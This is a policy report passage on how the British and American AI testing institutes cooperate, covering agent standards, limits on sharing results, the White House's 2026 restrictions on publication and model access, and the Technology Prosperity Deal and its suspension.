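A legal rule for mutual recognition of test results is further off. US federal law doesn't require a frontier model to pass a test before release, so there is no requirement that a British result could satisfy. Johnson (2026), in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*, reported in October that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds had urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent testing. If Congress or the administration required testing, developers would have a strong reason to ask for mutual recognition, to avoid taking equivalent tests in several countries.

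UK AISI and CAISI could start smaller by using each other's results when they advise ministers and officials. This would require only a common protocol and enough repeat runs to show that the two laboratories usually agree, not a law or an accreditation system.

### CAISI's AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI's largest standards project, which concerns AI agents, launched on 17 February 2026, according to NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. CAISI runs it with NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and the National Science Foundation, which funds research. The project supports industry-led standards, supports open-source protocols, and researches the security and identity of agents.

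A protocol is a set of rules that lets programs communicate. An agent's identity matters because it may log in to a bank or place an order for someone, and the bank or seller needs to know whose agent it is and what its owner has allowed it to do. If every company solves this problem differently, one company's agent may be unable to work with another's.

NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes a process in which the agency holds technical meetings, looks for gaps and publishes voluntary guidelines to inform the standards that industry develops. Companies may therefore settle some questions through widely used protocols before SC 42 votes.

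The work is still at an early stage. CAISI asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and received more than 80 substantive replies, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats discourage people from using agents. Most commenters thought established cybersecurity principles still applied but needed adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

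NIST also invited comments on a concept paper about agents' identity and authorisation, and planned meetings from April on barriers to adoption in particular industries. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series on identity, appeared in late October. The initiative does not appear to have produced a finished standard yet.

NIST named no foreign partner at the launch, and neither UK AISI nor any other foreign institute has an announced role, though foreign companies and governments could reply to the requests for comment. The initiative's international aim is American leadership in standards bodies. MeriTalk reported that the White House presented the initiative in India alongside new programmes for exporting American AI. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of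 U.S. AI" among CAISI's priorities. British or Canadian experts could still support an American proposal in SC 42, but they would probably see it only after American companies and officials had settled the main points.

This is a missed opportunity, because the British and Singaporean institutes have relevant experience from leading the Network's exercise on agents.

### Is it too early to write standards?

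Supporters of early standards worry mainly about fragmentation. NIST warned at the launch that, without trustworthy AI agents that can work together, innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption". Electrical plugs show the risk of waiting. By the time the IEC published a universal design in 1986, most countries already had their own plugs and sockets, and hardly any switched.

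Standards can also spread good practice to organisations that could not develop it themselves. For example, a small company without a specialist in agent security can follow a checklist that specialists wrote.

Some supporters also have a strategic reason. *Eyeing China's Growth, NIST Launches New Standards Initiative for AI Agents* (2026), published by FDD, a Washington research institute that focuses on national security, argues that the initiative would help the United States shape the development of agents in international bodies that Chinese entities "often dominate". That description is doubtful for SC 42, where ANSI has provided the secretariat since the committee began in 2017. But China is active in international standards work, and a country that doesn't take part leaves the drafting to others.

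Critics argue that the methods aren't ready to be made into standards. If a standard had required one of the unreliable automated judges from the Network's agent exercise, every laboratory that followed it would have repeated the judge's errors, and correcting the standard could have taken years.

Critics also object that standards favour whoever writes them. A large developer can pay several employees to attend committee meetings for three years, and it has an incentive to recommend methods it already uses. Supporters sometimes use the same point to argue for taking part. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised financial institutions that early participants may help shape standards before they affect procurement and supervision.

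Countries with a stake in a standard can also be absent from the committee that writes it. ASIS&T (2026), an association of information scientists, described a proposed ISO standard for writing traditional Mongolian script in Latin letters. The proposal listed China and Mongolia as relevant countries that were not yet participating members of the committee, so the committee's manager was to ask whether they wanted to join. Many countries that will use AI agents are in a similar position, because they have few experts to send.

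The argument for early standards is strongest where a standard doesn't depend on how capable models are. Laboratories can agree now on what records to keep, and companies can agree on how an agent identifies itself. Both would lose more by waiting than by choosing a slightly imperfect rule. A test of dangerous capabilities that is difficult for this year's models may be trivial for next year's, so institutes would do better to keep such tests in guidance they can revise within months. ISO also publishes technical specifications for subjects that are still developing, which committees review within three years.

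The larger institutes could help countries that can't afford to take part in the drafting by sharing their proposals before the national bodies take a position, whereas faster revision would not help these countries. Most existing agreements already provide for some cooperation on standards, so the institutes could do this without signing anything new.

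## What may the institutes tell each other, and what holds them back?

An institute can share its published guidance with a partner without anyone's permission. It may need the developer's permission to pass on a score for an unreleased model, and a warning about a planned attack may come from an intelligence agency that decides who sees it. The agreements treat all of this as information sharing, although the barriers differ a lot.

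### Five kinds of information

The table runs from the easiest kind to share to the hardest.

| Information | Example | Main barrier | What a partner needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | NIST's draft guidance on uplift | Almost none | Nothing |
| Test software | Inspect, UK AISI's free testing program | Some tests contain working attacks | A download, or secure storage for the attacks |
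| Unpublished test questions | The 32 private hacking challenges UK AISI used in 2024 | Contamination | The author's trust |
| Results on unreleased models | A hacking score from before release | Company confidentiality | The developer's consent |
| Intelligence on threats | A report that a criminal group is using a certain model | Secrecy law and national interest | Clearance, and the consent of the agency that produced the report |

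Much of the software is already public. UK AISI worked with two outside organisations, including the Vector Institute in Canada, to build an open library of Inspect tests that anyone can run without a memorandum.

Test questions are harder to share because they lose their value if they leak into training data, a problem called contamination. This can happen by accident if a researcher pastes a question into a chatbot or uploads a test log to a public website. If each institute had a 5% chance of leaking a set of questions in a given year, sharing the set would raise the chance of a leak to nearly 10%, and both institutes might miss it. Test writers can add a distinctive string of characters to their files so that developers can filter them out of training data, but this only works if developers look for the string.

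An institute can avoid the risk of contamination by keeping its test questions to itself and running them on its partner's behalf. But it then needs access to the same model as its partner, which company confidentiality may limit.

Criminal law protects the last two kinds of information. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it an offence for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 covers damaging disclosures by officials, including of information that another government supplied in confidence. A British tester who leaked a confidential American finding could therefore be committing a crime. Neither law rules out sharing that the developer or the other government has properly authorised, but both give a cautious official a reason to ask a lawyer first.

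### When a developer has let in only one institute

In their 2024 memorandum, Britain and the United States planned to share information within the limits of national law and contracts. These limits matter most when only one country has access to a model.

Suppose xAI gives CAISI an unreleased model and has no agreement with UK AISI. CAISI wrote its own tests, so it can normally share them with UK AISI, which can run them on the day the model is released. CAISI may not be free to share the scores, because they reveal something about a product that xAI has not announced. If its contract with xAI makes them confidential, CAISI has to ask xAI, which can agree, refuse or allow only a summary. Even the model's existence may be a secret. If xAI refuses, CAISI can say nothing and still keep its promise to UK AISI, because that promise doesn't cover information that a contract bars CAISI from sharing.

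A developer can avoid these requests by naming the partner institute in its contract from the start. Anthropic and OpenAI may have done something like this in 2024. When the American institute announced its agreements with the two companies that August, it said it planned to give them feedback in close collaboration with its British counterpart, and the joint tests followed within months. However, the announcement did not include the terms on which the two institutes could share results.

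The memorandum between Australia and Canada includes a published rule that each side should give reasonable notice before passing on the other's information. This is weaker than requiring consent, because the side that supplied the information has time to object but no clear veto. A developer worried about its next product would probably want the right to refuse.

In September 2026 the White House asked that American testers go first. The request did not rest on a contract, and the reason a senior official gave, Stan reported, was "because they're American companies". When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it made the model available only to a set of US organisations and promised to work with the government on adding international partners. The agreement between the institutes does not seem to have helped the British much. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses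 ban*, relays a Telegraph report that UK AISI regained its access after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied privately. The restored access covered unreleased models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the White House restricted in June 2026

The American government had already limited what CAISI could tell the public. On 9 June, a week after President Trump signed the order on early access to models, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story and names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of those officials. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyber-attacks or biological weapons.

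The instruction concerned publication, and the Journal's sources expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies. Five weeks earlier, the centre had signed three new testing agreements with developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach. The government therefore wanted more testing but fewer public results.

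Rivalry between agencies may also have played a part. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when to share the classified assessments of models' cyber capabilities with developers and researchers, according to a letter of 26 June from Senator Budd's office (2026). This is a higher barrier than company confidentiality, because a developer that wanted UK AISI to see a classified assessment of its own model could not simply send it, and might not have received it.

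Officials could impose the pause with a simple instruction because no law sets out CAISI's duties, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes.

There is little sign that the pause cut CAISI off from foreign institutes. Gizmodo's account mentions American agencies and the public, but no foreign partner. Six weeks after the news broke, CAISI and UK AISI published a joint report on Kimi K3, so the two could still work together and publish the results. But Kimi K3 is Chinese, and no similar report has appeared on an unreleased American model. Smaller institutes probably lost more than UK AISI, because they had relied on the public reports.

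Other restrictions that month affected foreigners directly. Day's *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic's 'Mythos' AI* (2026) reported on 13 June that Anthropic would disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all its customers as a result. Three days later, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that America's G7 partners, which include Britain, Canada and Japan, would also be refused access. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. These limits applied to the models rather than to CAISI's findings, but an institute that can't use a model can't repeat a partner's test of it.

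The pause on publication seems to have lasted longer than its stated reason. The White House finished the framework for early access on 3 August. Later that month members of Congress asked why the reports had stopped, and the Associated Press story carried by ABC News suggests that they had not resumed by November. The centre has still published guidance and the Kimi K3 report, so the pause apparently applies mainly to results on American models.

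### Five Eyes channels and the partners outside them

Britain and Canada can also share secrets through the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US that grew out of a British-American agreement of 1946. In their renewed partnership of October 2026, the two governments planned to improve information sharing, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting", in the Cabinet Office's words.

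The advantage is that the five countries already have secure networks, staff with clearances, and markings that show which governments may read a document. By convention, whoever receives a report does not pass it on without the consent of the agency that produced it. The two AI institutes would have needed years to build anything comparable.

However, the institutes do not run these channels, which mainly connect intelligence and cybersecurity agencies. The Canadian institute belongs to an industry ministry, so it will probably receive a British warning through Canada's cybersecurity agency, if that agency thinks the institute needs to know. CAISI has closer links to security agencies. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes a group that connects CAISI with the NSA and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, among others.

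Singapore, South Korea, Norway and the EU have all signed agreements on AI testing, but none belongs to the Five Eyes. Canada and South Korea, for example, agreed in July 2026 to exchange information on risks. If Britain sends Canada a sensitive report on a model that criminals are using, Canada can't forward it to Seoul unless Britain agrees. The Koreans may get a vaguer warning, or the same report through a separate arrangement with Britain, but probably later, and they may not know to ask for it.

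The alliance does sometimes issue public warnings. In June 2026 its members urged organisations to act on the cyber risks of AI. By DiMolfetta's summary, they warned that frontier AI could speed up both attack and defence. This is useful to a bank's security team, but far too general for an institute that wants to test for a particular threat.

Members of the Five Eyes and the G7 share reports about threats through these channels, but membership gives them no right to use one another's AI models. The White House reportedly refused Britain and Canada access to Anthropic's best models, even though both countries belong to both groups.

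### Staff exchanges

A visiting colleague can learn things that never get into a report, such as which tests failed and which results the team privately doubts. Four of Britain's six agreements mention staff exchanges, but even the Cabinet Office's announcement of the renewed partnership with Canada does not specify a scheme, number of posts or starting date.

Britain also took a simpler step in May 2024, when it announced that UK AISI would open an office in San Francisco, partly to strengthen its ties with the United States. Staff there are close to the largest developers, but they work for the British government and have no special right to see what CAISI sees.

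NIST has hosted guest researchers from abroad for decades, so it knows how to arrange a visit, but visits are harder to arrange when some of the work is classified. An American security clearance normally requires US citizenship, while British vetting usually requires several years' residence in the UK. Close allies can arrange to recognise each other's clearances, as they do for military postings. A visitor without a recognised clearance can work on published methods and open-weight models, but has to leave the room when colleagues discuss classified results. As more of the American testing becomes classified, there is less for a visitor to do. A rule like the one of June 2026 would restrict visitors further, because a British visitor at CAISI would be a foreign national and presumably could not use the model at all.

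Money is the next obstacle, because the home institute usually keeps paying the staff it lends out while losing their work. According to the story carried by ABC News, the American centre has about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also hired and lost a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. A small organisation with an acting head can't easily spare an experienced tester, or give one time to train a visitor.

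Conflicts of interest are harder to solve with money. For example, a British tester might spend six months at CAISI and see an unreleased model from a company that has no agreement with UK AISI. If British colleagues ask for advice on testing the same company's products a month after the tester returns, the tester is bound to secrecy but cannot forget what they saw. Many testers have also worked for AI developers or may want to, so a company could worry about where its secrets will end up. The institutes could keep visitors away from unreleased models, but this would remove much of the reason for the visit as well as most of the conflict.

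### Secrecy and checking

The institutes have good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed account of how a model broke into a network can help other attackers, and defenders need time to repair the flaws it used. Even a score alone can do some harm, because criminals can use it to find out which freely available model is much better at hacking than its rivals, and download that one. Developers might also stop volunteering their models if the results kept appearing in public before they had fixed the problems.

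Secrecy also protects the test itself, but this is a reason to withhold the questions, as Scale AI does with DualChem, not the scores.

Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at UK AISI, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, secrets may not be safer at home, and a foreign institute that can only send questions to a model, without holding its weights, is not the obvious weak point.

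The main argument against secrecy is that outsiders cannot find mistakes in unpublished results. If the British and American institutes had not both published their results on o1, readers would not know that the results conflicted. A secret score could be wrong, and ministers might rely on it for years.

In the letter from his office, Senator Ted Budd said that CAISI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped researchers and businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help other testers improve their own work. He supports the administration's aim of protecting American systems and asked only that it let CAISI publish where possible.

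Critics quoted in the Associated Press story fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the AI industry. Others think working closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. Outsiders never see the centre's reports, so they can't tell which has happened. The government's framework for early access is just as hard to check. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House declined to give key documents about it to a non-profit that had sued for them, despite an agreement in September.

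Having a partner institute check the result could be a useful compromise. UK AISI could repeat a confidential American test, or at least read the logs, without making public how the attack worked. This would catch some errors, but the public would have to trust two governments instead of one. UK AISI might also hesitate to contradict an American result, because it depends on the same developers and, as events in September showed, on the goodwill of the same White House.

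For most results, the institutes could publish the score, the number of tasks, the test conditions and the margin of error, but withhold the questions and the details of any attack. They could wait to publish until the developer had fixed the worst flaws. The Kimi K3 report shows that much of this is possible, since it gives scores and explains the limits of the tests without telling readers how to carry out an attack. Under the June order, though, the director of the NSA, not the institutes, decides whether to share a classified cyber assessment.

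## How is the cooperation tied to growth, exports and trade?

In September 2025, Britain and the United States made the partnership between their AI institutes part of a much larger economic package, the Technology Prosperity Deal. The deal would take effect only if separate trade talks made progress. Within three months, the American government had suspended the deal because of disputes over food, digital rules and other trade matters.

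President Trump and Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, signed the UK-US tech deal on 18 September, during Trump's state visit to Britain. It covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, with shorter passages on research security, 6G telecoms and private investment. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Google announced £31 billion of investment alongside the deal, mostly in AI infrastructure. The signed memorandum does not include those pledges.

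### The clause on the institutes

The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* lists eight areas of cooperation on AI:

1. joint research programmes between science agencies
2. new ways of using AI in science, such as automated laboratories
3. AI for space missions
4. "pro-innovation" AI policy and the adoption of British and American AI
5. exports of the "full stack" of chips, data centres and models
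6. secure AI infrastructure and hardware
7. training for workers
8. the partnership between CAISI and UK AISI

The memorandum lists the institutes last, but it doesn't rank the areas by priority. Its clause on them contains no number, date or new body, whereas other parts of the deal are more definite. Nuclear regulators are to aim for reactor design reviews within two years, Britain is to stop depending on Russian nuclear fuel by the end of 2028, and quantum researchers are to get a joint benchmarking taskforce.

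It gives the institutes "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They are to work towards best practices in metrology and standards for AI models, improve their understanding of what the most advanced models can do, and exchange talent.

Unlike the 2024 memorandum, which was about AI safety, the clause does not provide for a joint test or information sharing. The word "safety" appears only once in the deal, in the section on nuclear energy. According to the introduction to the AI section, the joint work on measurement and evaluation is meant to "enable adoption" and advance "collective security". Security is still an aim, but the governments now also want tests to help people start using AI.

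The clause is slightly firmer about staff, since it lists exchanging talent as an activity and not just as something to explore.

The White House described the change in stronger terms than the signed memorandum. It wrote in *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership, while the memorandum uses only the word "advancing". The announcement also quotes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as saying that the United States was "exporting its world-class tech stack" through the deal.

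### The terms, and the condition on trade

Most of the operating terms resemble those of the institutes' other agreements. The deal is not legally binding and commits neither government to spending money. Either government can leave by giving written notice. The two then agree on an end date, and if they can't, the deal is expected to end 180 days after the notice. The deal doesn't change existing agreements between the two countries, so the 2024 memorandum still stands.

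The governments also planned some oversight. Ministers would set up a working group within six months of the deal taking effect, and officials would review progress within a year and annually after that. The 2024 summary mentions no such review, so the reviews would have made it easier to check whether the institutes were doing what ministers had announced.

However, the deal takes effect only "alongside substantive progress" on the Economic Prosperity Deal, a trade arrangement the two countries announced in May 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *The US-UK Economic Prosperity Deal* describes that arrangement as more a framework for future action than a finished trade deal. The arrangement includes tariff cuts on selected goods, better access to the British market for some American farm products, and a list of subjects for later negotiation, such as digital regulation and export controls.

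The institutes' clause therefore depends on a second deal that is partly a plan to negotiate. The memorandum does not define "substantive progress" or name anyone to judge it, so each government can decide whether there has been enough. The deadlines for the working group and the review also run from the day the deal becomes operative, so neither government will miss a deadline if the deal never takes effect.

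### Similar deals with Japan and South Korea

The United States signed two more Technology Prosperity Deals in late October 2025. The Cabinet Office of Japan's *Memorandum of Cooperation Regarding the Technology Prosperity Deal* (2025) also has eight AI items, and the seventh commits CAISI and Japan's AI Safety Institute to "advancing and refocusing" their partnership. In this case, the word "refocusing" is in the signed text. The institutes are to study advanced models and the uses of AI in particular sectors, "to drive continued AI adoption".

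Japan and the United States also plan to promote exports of AI products together with "related standards", and to harmonise their guidelines where they can. Standards can help companies sell their products. For example, if Japanese buyers ask for tests that American companies already carry out, those companies have less work to do before a sale than rivals that use other methods.

According to the White House's *The United States Signs Technology Prosperity Deals with Japan and Korea* (2025), CAISI and the Korean institute are to refocus on "metrology and standards innovation", and the United States and South Korea are to coordinate AI exports and strengthen the protection of technology. Digital Watch's *Alliance science pact lifts US–Korea cooperation on AI, quantum, 6G, and space* also mentions safety standards among the plans for AI.

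The table compares the three clauses with the memorandum of 2024. A dash means the published clause or summary does not cover the point.

| | UK-US, April 2024 | US-UK, September 2025 | US-Japan, October 2025 | US-South Korea, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | AI safety | Secure AI innovation | AI innovation, through secure and trustworthy AI | – |
| Measurement and standards | Shared approach to evaluations | Best practices | Best practices; industry standards | Metrology and standards |
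| Advanced models | At least one joint test | Better understanding | Better understanding, including of uses in particular sectors | – |
| Staff exchange | To explore | Yes | – | – |
| Information sharing | Yes | – | – | – |
| Start | On signature | With progress on the trade deal | On signature | On the last signature |

None of the three later deals is binding or commits money, and only the British one depends on a separate trade deal. The Japanese deal took effect once both sides had signed it, and Hoodline's *U.S. and South Korea Sign Groundbreaking MOU* (2025) reports the same of the Korean one. The Korean deal still touches on trade, since American officials plan to work with Korea to reduce the burdens on technology companies and remove barriers to new ways of hosting data. Similar demands about digital rules are part of the talks on which the British deal depends.

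Cole Donovan, a former State Department and White House science official, told McKenzie (2025) in *US Signs Tech Deals with Japan and South Korea* that new projects might need to go through each country's normal process of proposals and reviews, which could take years.

### CAISI's part in the AI Action Plan

The deals follow the Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* (archived by AGORA, 2025), published in July 2025. The plan aims to speed up innovation, build infrastructure and lead in international diplomacy and security. Kratsios mentioned it when he signed the Japanese deal.

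CAISI appears throughout the plan, which repeats Lutnick's instructions to test models for national security risks and to examine adversaries' systems. The centre's other tasks include:

- checking whether Chinese models censor their answers or follow the Communist Party's line
- helping federal agencies run their own evaluations, and holding meetings for them and for researchers at least twice a year
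- supporting research into how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them resist attacks
- helping to write security standards for data centres that handle military and intelligence work

CAISI later cited the plan as its mandate for security work with American developers, in NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation*.

None of these tasks involves a foreign institute. The plan treats allies mainly as customers for American AI and as partners in keeping technology from adversaries. The Commerce Department, which contains CAISI, is to collect proposals from groups of companies for complete export packages. The plan argues that countries unable to buy American systems would turn to America's rivals. It also says allies should adopt American export controls, and suggests tariffs as one way to pressure those that supply adversaries instead.

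The growth strategy says that large organisations were adopting AI too slowly, especially in healthcare, and lists distrust, complicated regulation and a lack of clear risk standards among the reasons. It includes testing because measurement and standards could remove some of that distrust. Two months later, the same reasoning appeared in the British deal's line about using evaluations to "enable adoption".

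### The suspension of December 2025

The US stopped implementing its technology deal with Britain in the second week of December (Fattahi, *US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal*, 2025). Peter Kyle, by then Britain's business secretary, was in Washington that week for talks on the wider trade deal. The Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025) reported on 16 December that officials had confirmed the pause the day before, and that some suggested the US was using it as leverage.

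Kratsios then gave a public explanation on X, quoted in ITPro's *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. He cited the memorandum's trade clause and said he hoped to resume work "once the UK has made substantial progress in implementing its commitments". The signed text, however, refers to progress without making Britain alone responsible for it.

His statement did not name a particular dispute, and the press reports differ about which mattered most. Reuters' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) gives digital regulation and food standards as the American concerns. The Financial Times emphasised rules on food and industrial goods, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal*. Fattahi identifies three main disputes:

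- **Food:** Britain bans chlorine-washed chicken and hormone-treated beef. In the May trade deal it had agreed to admit 13,000 tonnes of hormone-free American beef, but the bans remained.
- **Digital tax:** Britain charges a 2% tax on the revenue that large companies earn from British users of search engines, social media and online marketplaces. It raises about £800 million a year, much of it from American companies, and the government had kept it in the November budget.
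- **Online safety:** The Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. American officials were reportedly also worried about restrictions on chatbots that Britain had proposed earlier that month.

The proposed chatbot restrictions concerned AI directly, but none of the reported disputes was about how the institutes tested models. The British government replied that it wanted to resume work "as quickly as possible", and both sides agreed to continue the trade talks in the new year.

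In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the two governments had tentatively restarted work. Reuters relayed the report on 25 February but could not immediately confirm it. The discussions covered civil nuclear technology and a joint fusion summit, and the short Reuters account doesn't mention the AI institutes. On 26 February Kanishka Narayan, then a junior technology minister, answered a question in Parliament about the state of the talks and called the United States a "close ally and tech partner" (Parallel Parliament, *Trade Agreements*, 2026).

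The two Asian deals were moving faster, and neither South Korea nor Japan had to finish a separate trade negotiation first. The Asia Business Daily's *Launch of Korea-U.S. Technology Prosperity MOU Implementation Working Group* (2026) reports that South Korea and the United States agreed on 19 February to set up a working group with specialised subcommittees. In March the White House announced that the US and Japan were cooperating on biotechnology and medicine supplies under their deal.

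Kyle still thought the British deal was a good model. In June he suggested that Britain and the European Union explore a similar technology partnership, according to *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU* (Martuscelli, 2026).

Trade pressure returned that summer, when the Trump administration threatened 100% tariffs on countries with digital taxes and insisted this was "not a bluff". *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026) reported in August that Britain might compromise. According to Kirkwood, the government was willing to discuss the tax but preferred to replace it with an international solution once one existed. Campaigners urged ministers not to give up the tax in return for a trade deal.

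On 27 October 2026 Kirkwood said the Technology Prosperity Deal had been partly revived. The talks on the tax and online safety were still stuck, and some of the companies' investment pledges had fallen through.

### Did the institutes keep working together?

The two institutes kept working together during 2026, though there is little public evidence about the first weeks after the deal was suspended. Both were members of the Network when it agreed its preliminary list of good testing practices in February. Staff from both wrote a guide to analysing test logs, published that year. In July the institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3, when the deal had still not fully resumed.

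This is unsurprising, because the institutes could rely on the 2024 memorandum, which had no trade condition, and on their own contracts with developers. Neither the joint assessment nor the guide needed anything that only the new deal could provide.

Fattahi correctly predicted that the suspension would not end cooperation on AI safety, but also wrote that it removed the structure meant to deepen that cooperation. For the institutes, that structure consisted of one clause, a ministerial working group and an annual review. Losing the review mattered most, because ministers might have asked each year what the institutes had achieved. Talent exchanges may also have suffered, since neither government has announced a scheme. But Britain and Canada have also made slow progress on exchanges, without any trade dispute, so the suspension is not the obvious cause.

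Military cooperation on AI also went ahead. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported on 23 September that the two countries' defence ministries were setting up a partnership on AI and autonomous systems. The next day, news broke that the White House had asked for American officials to test new models before UK AISI did. That request interrupted the institute's work more directly than the suspension had. It does not seem to have been part of the trade dispute, because the White House dropped it in October while the talks on tax and online safety were still stalled.

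### The arguments for linking tests to growth

Supporters expect trusted tests to speed up adoption. A hospital, for example, can't easily check a model itself, so it may put off buying one until somebody it trusts has tested it. The comments CAISI received about AI agents lend this some support, since commenters widely agreed that security threats discourage people from using agents.

However, most of the institutes' joint results have little bearing on what buyers of AI need to know. A hospital that wants software to write up doctors' notes, for example, learns very little from a test of whether a model can attack a browser. NIST's voluntary guidance on agents is closer to what such a buyer needs, but no foreign institute has an announced role in developing it.

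A good test will also slow the adoption of some products. That isn't a reason to avoid testing, since buyers have little reason to trust a tester that approves everything. But ministers who expect tests to increase sales may be disappointed when an important domestic product does badly on one.

The second argument is that a single set of tests would cost companies less. The Japanese deal takes a small step towards this because it makes interoperable guidelines a goal. But none of the deals requires one government to accept the other's test results, so the savings are still mostly hypothetical. NIST and Japan's institute had completed their two crosswalks in 2024, a year before their governments signed the prosperity deal.

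Supporters have better evidence for a third argument, that an institute useful to industry keeps its political support. The Trump administration cancelled President Biden's main executive order on AI but kept the institute Biden's government had created, now called CAISI, and gave it many tasks. Members of both parties have since sponsored bills to strengthen CAISI's legal basis.

The economic framing didn't put off everyone who worries about dangerous AI. In its paper *The Trump Administration's AI Action Plan*, IAPS, a think tank concerned with AI security, welcomed the plan's emphasis on CAISI-led national security tests. Peter Wildeford, one of its senior advisers, was pleased that the administration was taking "AI security and reliability seriously". Legal researchers at LawAI also welcomed the plan's focus on CAISI writing standards with industry.

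Political support has not brought CAISI much money or the freedom to publish. UK AISI is much better funded, and Kyle justified its work mainly on security grounds, not growth. An institute can apparently also win support by being useful to security officials.

### The arguments against

One criticism is that a growth agenda narrows what the institutes study. The 2025 clause does leave out joint tests and information sharing. The Action Plan also directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. American testers would now get little encouragement to work on those subjects with British colleagues.

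The most serious dangers are still in scope, however. The Action Plan covers weapons, cyber-attacks and the difficulty of understanding or controlling advanced models, and NIST's draft guidance on uplift directly concerns the danger from weapons. Seven months before it signed the deal, Britain had also decided that its institute would not deal with bias or free speech. Both governments had therefore already narrowed the work, and the clause mostly confirmed their decisions. The narrower scope may even make cooperation easier, because the two governments disagree strongly about online speech but both want to know whether a model can break into a power company's network.

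Critics also worry that the institutes testing AI models depend on people who promote those models. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which is supposed to help sell American AI abroad. A CAISI report that an American model was unsafe could embarrass the department promoting it to foreign buyers. Britain has a milder version of the problem. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for both UK AISI and the adoption of AI in public services, and the government wants investment from some of the companies whose models the institute tests.

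The American record gives some grounds for concern. Most of the assessments CAISI published in 2026 were of Chinese models, while the pause on reports seems to have affected mostly American ones. A government might do this to protect its exports, or because it feared the reports would help hackers.

There is less sign of a problem in Britain. UK AISI kept publishing reports on the hacking abilities of American models in 2026, even though British ministers wanted investment from their developers. A foreign partner can be a useful check because the British government gains much less than the American one from each sale of an American model. The check works only if the partner has access to the model and is free to publish what it finds.

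The last objection is that safety work becomes a bargaining chip. The suspension shows that this can happen to a deal containing such work. The International Bar Association's *Tech and the special relationship* suggests that the US may have linked the two sets of talks either because Britain has very little to offer in technology or because the Americans were trying to force concessions on several subjects at once. The first explanation seems too harsh for AI testing, where UK AISI has more money than its American partner. But this advantage did not protect the deal, perhaps because the institutes were such a small part of it.

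Britain could make concessions too. Kirkwood asks whether it will give up some of its power to regulate technology companies in return for closer ties with Washington. If it did, cooperation on AI would depend partly on changes to a tax or an online safety law that are unrelated to testing models.

The damage to the institutes has been limited because their older memorandum was separate from the 2025 deal. If the deal had replaced it, the damage would probably have been worse, since no agreement in force would have covered the joint work. Governments can avoid this risk without giving up their economic aims. The Japanese deal has much the same aims as the British one but no condition about a trade deal. The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 builds partly on an earlier agreement about growth, but it doesn't make the institutes wait for trade talks. A government can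 still stop a non-binding deal of this kind at any time, but the deal contains no clause that encourages stopping it over disputes about beef or taxes.

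## Why work in pairs instead of through a wider body?

An agreement between two institutes depends on good relations between their governments. A wider body can keep working when two of its members are in dispute, and it can include countries that neither of them would have chosen as a partner.

Governments have three main alternatives to working in pairs. They can work through the existing Network, cooperate with a regulator such as the EU's AI Office, or agree on a global framework, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for in November 2026.

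### Forty-five agreements or one

Linking every pair of the Network's ten members would take 45 bilateral agreements (10 × 9 / 2), while a common text would be a single agreement signed by all ten. Adding an eleventh member would take ten more bilateral agreements, or one more signature on the common text. Linking every pair of the United Nations' 193 members would take 18,528 agreements.

Governments have linked far fewer than the 45 possible pairs of Network members. The nine agreements they announced between April 2024 and November 2026 link only seven pairs, because two are between Britain and Canada and one is with Norway, which isn't a member. The American deals with Japan and South Korea, and the cooperation that the EU and the US announced in April 2024, bring the total to ten.

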